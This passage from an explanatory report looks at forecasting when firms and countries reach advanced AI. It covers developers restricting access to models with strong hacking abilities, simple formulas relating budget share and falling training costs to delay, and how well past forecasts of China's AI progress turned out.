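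### Who is allowed to use the best models

A firm with the money and skills to use a model may still be unable to get it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and did not release the model to the public. The company gave access to about a dozen large partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair the flaws first.

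OpenAI restricts access to some abilities within a single model, GPT-6 Astra. It rated Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety rules. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers gets the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A company could therefore use Astra to write its accounting software but be unable to use it to attack its own network as a test.

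The case for such limits is strongest where harm spreads faster than benefit. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. A criminal group of five people can start using a new hacking ability within days, while a hospital may take months to install the patch.

Even so, they oppose strict government limits on what developers may release. They call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not happened yet, restricts people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Release limits can do all three, and they also take useful tools away from the many people who would not misuse them. They see testing before release as much less drastic, because it gives defenders time to prepare. They would rather spend money making society harder to damage.

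How much a developer achieves by restricting access to an AI capability depends on how soon someone else offers the same capability. In mid-2026, the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so restricting access gives defenders roughly that long to prepare. That is enough time to fix a flaw in a web browser that updates itself, but it may do little for a factory whose control software nobody has updated in ten years.

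The limits can also give the chosen organisations an advantage over their rivals. A bank on Anthropic's list could look for flaws in its own systems months before a bank that was not. Smaller firms and poorer countries still benefit when Apple or Microsoft repairs a widely used product, but they have to wait for access to examine their own software.

Access to AI also depends on a user's country. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, and the Chinese government requires companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. Developers and governments cannot easily cut off access to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

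## Making a forecast of which actors reach advanced AI and when

A forecast of when a particular bank, army or country will reach advanced AI benefits from using all four views together, because each explains a different part of the delay. Rivalry affects how much an actor wants the technology and how long its government will keep forbidding it. Money and organisation limit how soon the actor can act. Early dominance matters if the leader can keep its methods secret and outspend everyone else. A good supply of engineers shortens the time an actor needs to change how it works.

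A forecaster can add these delays together. For actor *i*,

$$T_i=T_0+R_i+K_i+P_i+O_i$$

Here *T*₀ is the date when someone first builds the capability. *R* is the delay from having fewer resources than the leader, and *K* is the time it takes to learn the leader's methods. *P* is the wait for permission from suppliers, regulators or governments, and *O* is the time it takes to reorganise. An actor that uses someone else's model can skip most of *R* and *K*, while one that only wants to build a model may need little *O*.

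"Advanced AI" is too vague to forecast a date for. A forecaster could instead ask when an AI agent will fix nine out of ten faults in a company's billing software, where each fault would take a programmer a day. The forecaster also has to specify whether the actor will build, copy or use the agent. A forecast about use should include how much the actor will use it, for instance for half of all the faults.

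Forecasting when AI will reach a given capability is easier than forecasting which firm will get there first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on one scale and found that the best were improving by about 0.55 units a year. The top ten, which came from several firms, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. Suppose one firm leads another by four months, and each firm's next model could come early or late with a standard deviation of six months. If those errors are independent, the leading firm will be first only about 68 per cent of the time.

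### How long a smaller budget delays an actor

Suppose the leader spends *B* to build a capability, and the cost of building the same capability then falls by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years it costs *B*/*g*ᵗ. An actor whose budget is a share *s* of the leader's can afford it when

$$\frac{B}{g^{t}}=sB,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln g}$$

An actor's wait is proportional to the logarithm of the leader's budget divided by its own, so an actor with 1 per cent of the leader's budget waits only twice as long as one with 10 per cent.

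The factor *g* combines the gains from better methods and cheaper chips, which multiply (Hernandez and Brown, 2020, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*). If methods improve threefold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation as the year before, *g* is 3 × 1.4 = 4.2. The 1.4 is an illustrative value between the figure of about 1.3 used in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) and Epoch AI's estimate of 1.49 for chips sold since 2023. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for methods is about six rather than three, which would double *g* to about 8.4.

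| Share of the leader's budget | Wait if *g* = 4.2 | Wait if *g* = 8.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 10% | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 1% | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.1% | 4.8 years | 3.2 years |

In an older example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year, which is close to the lower figure.

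The same formula can convert a difference in know-how into a delay. An actor whose methods need *k* times as much computation as the leader's waits an extra ln(*k*)/ln(*g*) years, so methods half as efficient delay it by about six months when *g* is 4.2. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and estimated that DeepSeek used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, which is equivalent to a lead of about seven months. They also found that computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, so an actor that wants to be first probably gains more from additional chips than from secret methods. Their data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new.

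Permission is harder to put into a formula, but the falling cost of training limits how long a refusal to sell chips can hold an actor back. Suppose an embargo leaves a country with 1 per cent of the chips the leader used to build a capability. The country gains nothing from cheaper chips, but it may still learn better methods. If those methods cut the chips needed to a third each year, it can build the same capability after ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could eventually lose the ability to control training through chips, for example if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

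### The frontier moves too

An actor that waits 1.6 years can build what the leader built 1.6 years ago, but by then the leader has built something better. Pilz and colleagues call these two results of cheaper training the "access effect", where more actors can afford a given level of performance, and the "performance effect", where every actor gets more performance from the same budget. They took both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which Dafoe wrote with Aaron Tucker and Markus Anderljung.

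In one illustration, a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual all start out unable to train a model with some "Capability X". As training gets cheaper, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has Capability X, the other two have far more capable models.

The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone learns new methods at the same time, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. The gap widens when leaders' budgets grow faster and leaders keep their methods private. Rented and open-weight models let followers use a capability long before they could afford to build it.

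Growing budgets make a large difference to the formula. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5 times a year. A follower that keeps its budget fixed at a tenth of the leader's present one waits 1.6 years for today's best capability when *g* is 4.2. For the capability the leader builds a year from now, it waits almost 2.5 years. But if the follower's budget also grows 3.5 times a year, the wait is

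$$\frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln g+\ln 3.5}$$

or about ten months. A forecaster should therefore look at how fast an actor's budget is growing as well as at its size.

Whether the gap closes also depends on what people want from the AI model. Pilz and colleagues note that followers catch up where performance has a ceiling, as in recognising handwritten digits, but that even a small lead can be worth a lot in a contest such as share trading. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) supports the point about ceilings with a mathematical model of a leader whose spending keeps growing and a follower whose spending doesn't, where both benefit equally from better methods and chips. In this model, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of a fixed set of tasks done correctly.

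When a performance measure has no maximum, the gap closes only if performance rises more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is the computation used in training. Hardly anything rises that slowly, since log log *C* (in base 10) goes only from 1.30 to 1.41 when *C* grows a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ operations.

Fogelson and colleagues imagine two programmers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so in the long run she will hardly notice the difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, so he will always have a reason to pay for the best model.

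A small difference in percentage accuracy can hide a large gap. Going from 98 to 99 per cent correct halves the errors, and under one standard scaling law that takes about 90 times as much computation. With a fixed budget and a *g* of 4.2, an actor would have to wait about three years for that much computation. The difference might not matter to someone who uses the model to draft e-mails, but it would matter to a company that runs it for thousands of steps without supervision.

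### Two invented actors

Company A wants to build the billing agent itself. It has 10 per cent of the leader's budget but pays twice as much for its chips, so its effective share is 5 per cent. The doubled price is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, gave about a third of the performance per dollar of the better-known H100. Company A also learns new methods six months late. With *g* at 4.2, it builds the agent after

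$$\frac{\ln 20}{\ln 4.2}+0.5\approx 2.6\text{ years}$$

Company B only wants to use such an agent. Four months after the leader builds it, another developer publishes an equally good open-weight model, and B downloads it. B then spends two years connecting the agent to its records, retraining its staff and deciding who checks the work. It starts using the capability about 2.3 years after the leader builds the agent.

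Running costs are unlikely to delay B further. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of about five to ten each year. At that rate, if the agent initially costs ten times what B can afford, B can afford it after 1.0 to 1.4 years, while B is still reorganising.

B finishes only three months before A, so a modest change in any one input reverses the order.

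| Input | Starting value | A finishes first if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in training cost, *g* | 4.2 times | Above 5.1 times |
| A's share of the leader's budget | 10% | Above 14% |
| What A pays for chips | 2 times the leader's price | Below 1.4 times |
| A's delay in learning methods | 6 months | Below 3 months |
| B's wait for a model | 4 months | Above 7 months |
| B's time to reorganise | 24 months | Above 27 months |

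B might well wait longer than seven months. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. If B wants to run the agent on an ordinary desktop computer for privacy and has to wait the full year, B finishes after three years, behind A.

Some of these inputs are much less certain than others. Ho and colleagues' estimates of yearly improvement in methods range from none to 50-fold. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, that range means A could finish between 1.2 and 9.4 years from now. B's date depends mostly on its own reorganisation.

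The two companies also reach the agent in different senses. If A needs two years to reorganise after training its model, it won't start using the agent until year 4.6. It could start much sooner by downloading the open-weight model and reorganising while it trains its own.

If each date has a standard deviation of one year and the errors are independent, B has a 57 per cent chance of finishing first. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that A's supplier or government permanently denies it the chips, B's chance of finishing first rises to about 66 per cent, and A's chance of building the agent within three years is 53 per cent.

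An average can be misleading when the uncertainty is between two very different scenarios. If agents can do most of the co-invention themselves, B might reorganise in six months and finish after ten months. If the obstacles are mostly laws and habits, B might need five years to reorganise and finish after 5.3 years. The average of those dates is about three years, but B would not finish then in either case. If A finishes after 2.6 years, the chance that B finishes first is the chance that agents can do most of the co-invention. For the same reason, Nagar and Eaves advise governments to plan separately for fast and slow diffusion.

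### Where the sum can go wrong

Delays can overlap. B could start cleaning up its customer records before any suitable model exists. A's two delays also overlap a little, because chips get cheaper during the six months A spends catching up on methods. If only the improvement in methods reaches A late, A finishes after about 2.5 years instead of 2.6.

Delays can also share a cause. A company with little money often has trouble both hiring researchers and persuading chip suppliers to serve it. If three delays each have a standard deviation of six months, the standard deviation of their total is about ten months when they are independent and 18 months when they are perfectly correlated. A forecaster who treats delays with a shared cause as independent will therefore be too confident.

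The formula uses the same *g* for large and small budgets, which is probably wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that better methods had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed or replaced improvements one at a time in small models and measured how much efficiency each added. In small training runs, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain in total. Most of the rest seems to have come from methods that help more as training runs get larger, particularly the transformer.

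Over those 11 years, a 22,000-fold gain works out to about 2.5 times a year, and a hundredfold gain to about 1.5 times. With the same gain from chips, an actor with 1 per cent of the leader's budget would wait 3.7 years at the higher rate and about six at the lower one. The lower rate is probably too pessimistic for most serious competitors, because 1 per cent of a frontier budget still buys a far larger training run than those in the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar objection to models in which better methods help equally at every scale.

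Secrecy makes *T*₀ uncertain. If a developer uses a model privately for six months before announcing it, outsiders will date *T*₀ six months too late and underestimate how far behind the followers are. A secret government project could be missing from the forecast. A forecaster can allow for secrecy by giving *T*₀ a range that starts well before the first public release.

### Choosing historical cases

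History is most useful for estimating *O*, the time needed to reorganise, because nobody has a formula for it. But the choice of historical case can matter more than all the arithmetic above. The US Navy adopted continuous-aim firing about seven years after Scott's first trials, while American factories took some 40 years to get most of the benefit from electric motors. A forecaster who compares B to a navy learning to use better gunsights will therefore predict a much earlier date than one who compares it to a factory built around shafts and belts.

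A forecaster can avoid picking a historical case for the answer it gives by deciding which features matter before looking up how long each case took. For B, those features might be how many jobs have to change, who can block the change, whether a rival is threatening the company, and whether it can get the technology free. Different delays may also need different cases. Brazil's dreadnoughts are a good guide to how quickly a country can buy what it can't build, but a poor guide to how long it takes to train a crew.

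People mostly remember the adoptions that succeeded, which makes delays look shorter than they were. Suppose ten countries hear about a technology at the same time. Fifty years later, six have adopted it, after an average of 20 years, and four still haven't. A historian who studies only the adopters will report an average delay of 20 years. The average for all ten is at least 32 years and could be much higher. The sample should therefore include failures such as China's first railway.

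With so few cases, even a perfect record is weak evidence. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for someone who starts with no idea how likely a result is. After seeing it *k* times in *n* trials, the chance of seeing it again is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Ding's theory fits all three of his industrial revolutions, so Laplace's rule of succession gives an 80 per cent chance that it will fit the next one. That estimate is generous, because the rule assumes that the cases are alike and that nobody chose them because they fit the theory.

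### Forecasts that have come due

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, forecast China's progress in AI at a conference. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) quotes him as saying that "by 2020, they will have caught up" and "by 2025, they will be better than us". He thought China would dominate the industry by 2030.

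Schmidt predicted that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and be better by 2025. Neither happened in building the best general-purpose models. Huawei took about a year to match the size of GPT-3, and the best Chinese models were still some months behind in 2025. But Schmidt didn't say what "better" meant, and by 2025 China was ahead in some other areas, such as the number of industrial robots in its factories.

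Schmidt's dates closely followed a plan that the Chinese government had published that July. A plan helps in judging how hard a government will try, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the country will have the chips and know-how it needs. The American chip controls of 2022 added a delay in getting permission to buy chips, which the plan could not have included. Schmidt later erred in the other direction. In May 2024 he put the American lead at two or three years, but eight months later DeepSeek released R1, only four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

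Forecasts about research papers were more accurate. In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, Cady and Etzioni extrapolated trends from more than two million papers published through 2018. They expected China to pass the United States in the most-cited half of AI papers in 2019, the top 10 per cent in 2020 and the top 1 per cent by 2025. The investor Kai-Fu Lee thought China would take longer, according to TechNode's *China may overtake the US with the best AI research in just two years* (2019).

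A later count by the newspaper group Nikkei and the publisher Elsevier put China ahead in the most-cited 10 per cent of AI papers from 2019, a year earlier than Cady and Etzioni had expected. Nikkei and Elsevier used a different collection of papers, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but the forecast was right that China would take the lead. The forecast for the top 1 per cent is harder to judge. Stanford University's AI Index found that American institutions still produced more of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2023 than Chinese ones, though that is a much smaller group.

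Cady and Etzioni had an easier task than Schmidt because they chose something they could count and the gap was already small. Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?* gives China 26.5 per cent of the top tenth of papers in 2018 and the United States 29 per cent. But anyone who had used their forecast to predict who would build the best language model would have been wrong. None of these forecasts included a probability, so nobody can tell whether the forecasters were unlucky or overconfident.

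### Signs to watch

Each of the four views points to different evidence to collect before the forecast date, and to findings that should make a forecaster trust that view less.

| View | What to watch | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and competition | Whether actors drop restrictions soon after a close rival gains an advantage | Exposed actors leave a large advantage unused for years |
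| Money and organisation | Chip orders, new data centres, and who inside an organisation can approve changes | Rich, flexible organisations adopt no sooner than poor, rigid ones |
| Early dominance | Leaders' profits, how well they keep staff and secrets, and whether followers' lag grows | Followers keep catching up within months and leaders' profits disappear |
| Wide diffusion | Use by small firms in ordinary industries, training of ordinary engineers, and finished output | The countries that use AI most widely gain no more productivity than others |

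The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares countries by their investment in AI, the performance of their models and how widely people use them. A forecaster should not combine these three measures into one score.

Some signs give much more warning than others. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a forecaster can count construction sites to predict roughly who will have the most computing power two years from now. By contrast, a government can withdraw a chip licence overnight. AI use changes slowly, but it also takes a long time to measure, and Nagar and Eaves want governments to start collecting better data on it now.

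A sudden acceleration at the frontier would change every date in the forecast. Ho and colleagues tested with simulated data whether their scale could detect one. It usually picked up a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months when all developers sped up. But in simulations with no acceleration, it gave a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the test always detects a real doubling. After an alarm, the chance that progress has really sped up is only

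$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times0.38}\approx 23\%$$

So the forecaster should look for other evidence, such as followers' lags growing at the same time, before moving all the dates forward.
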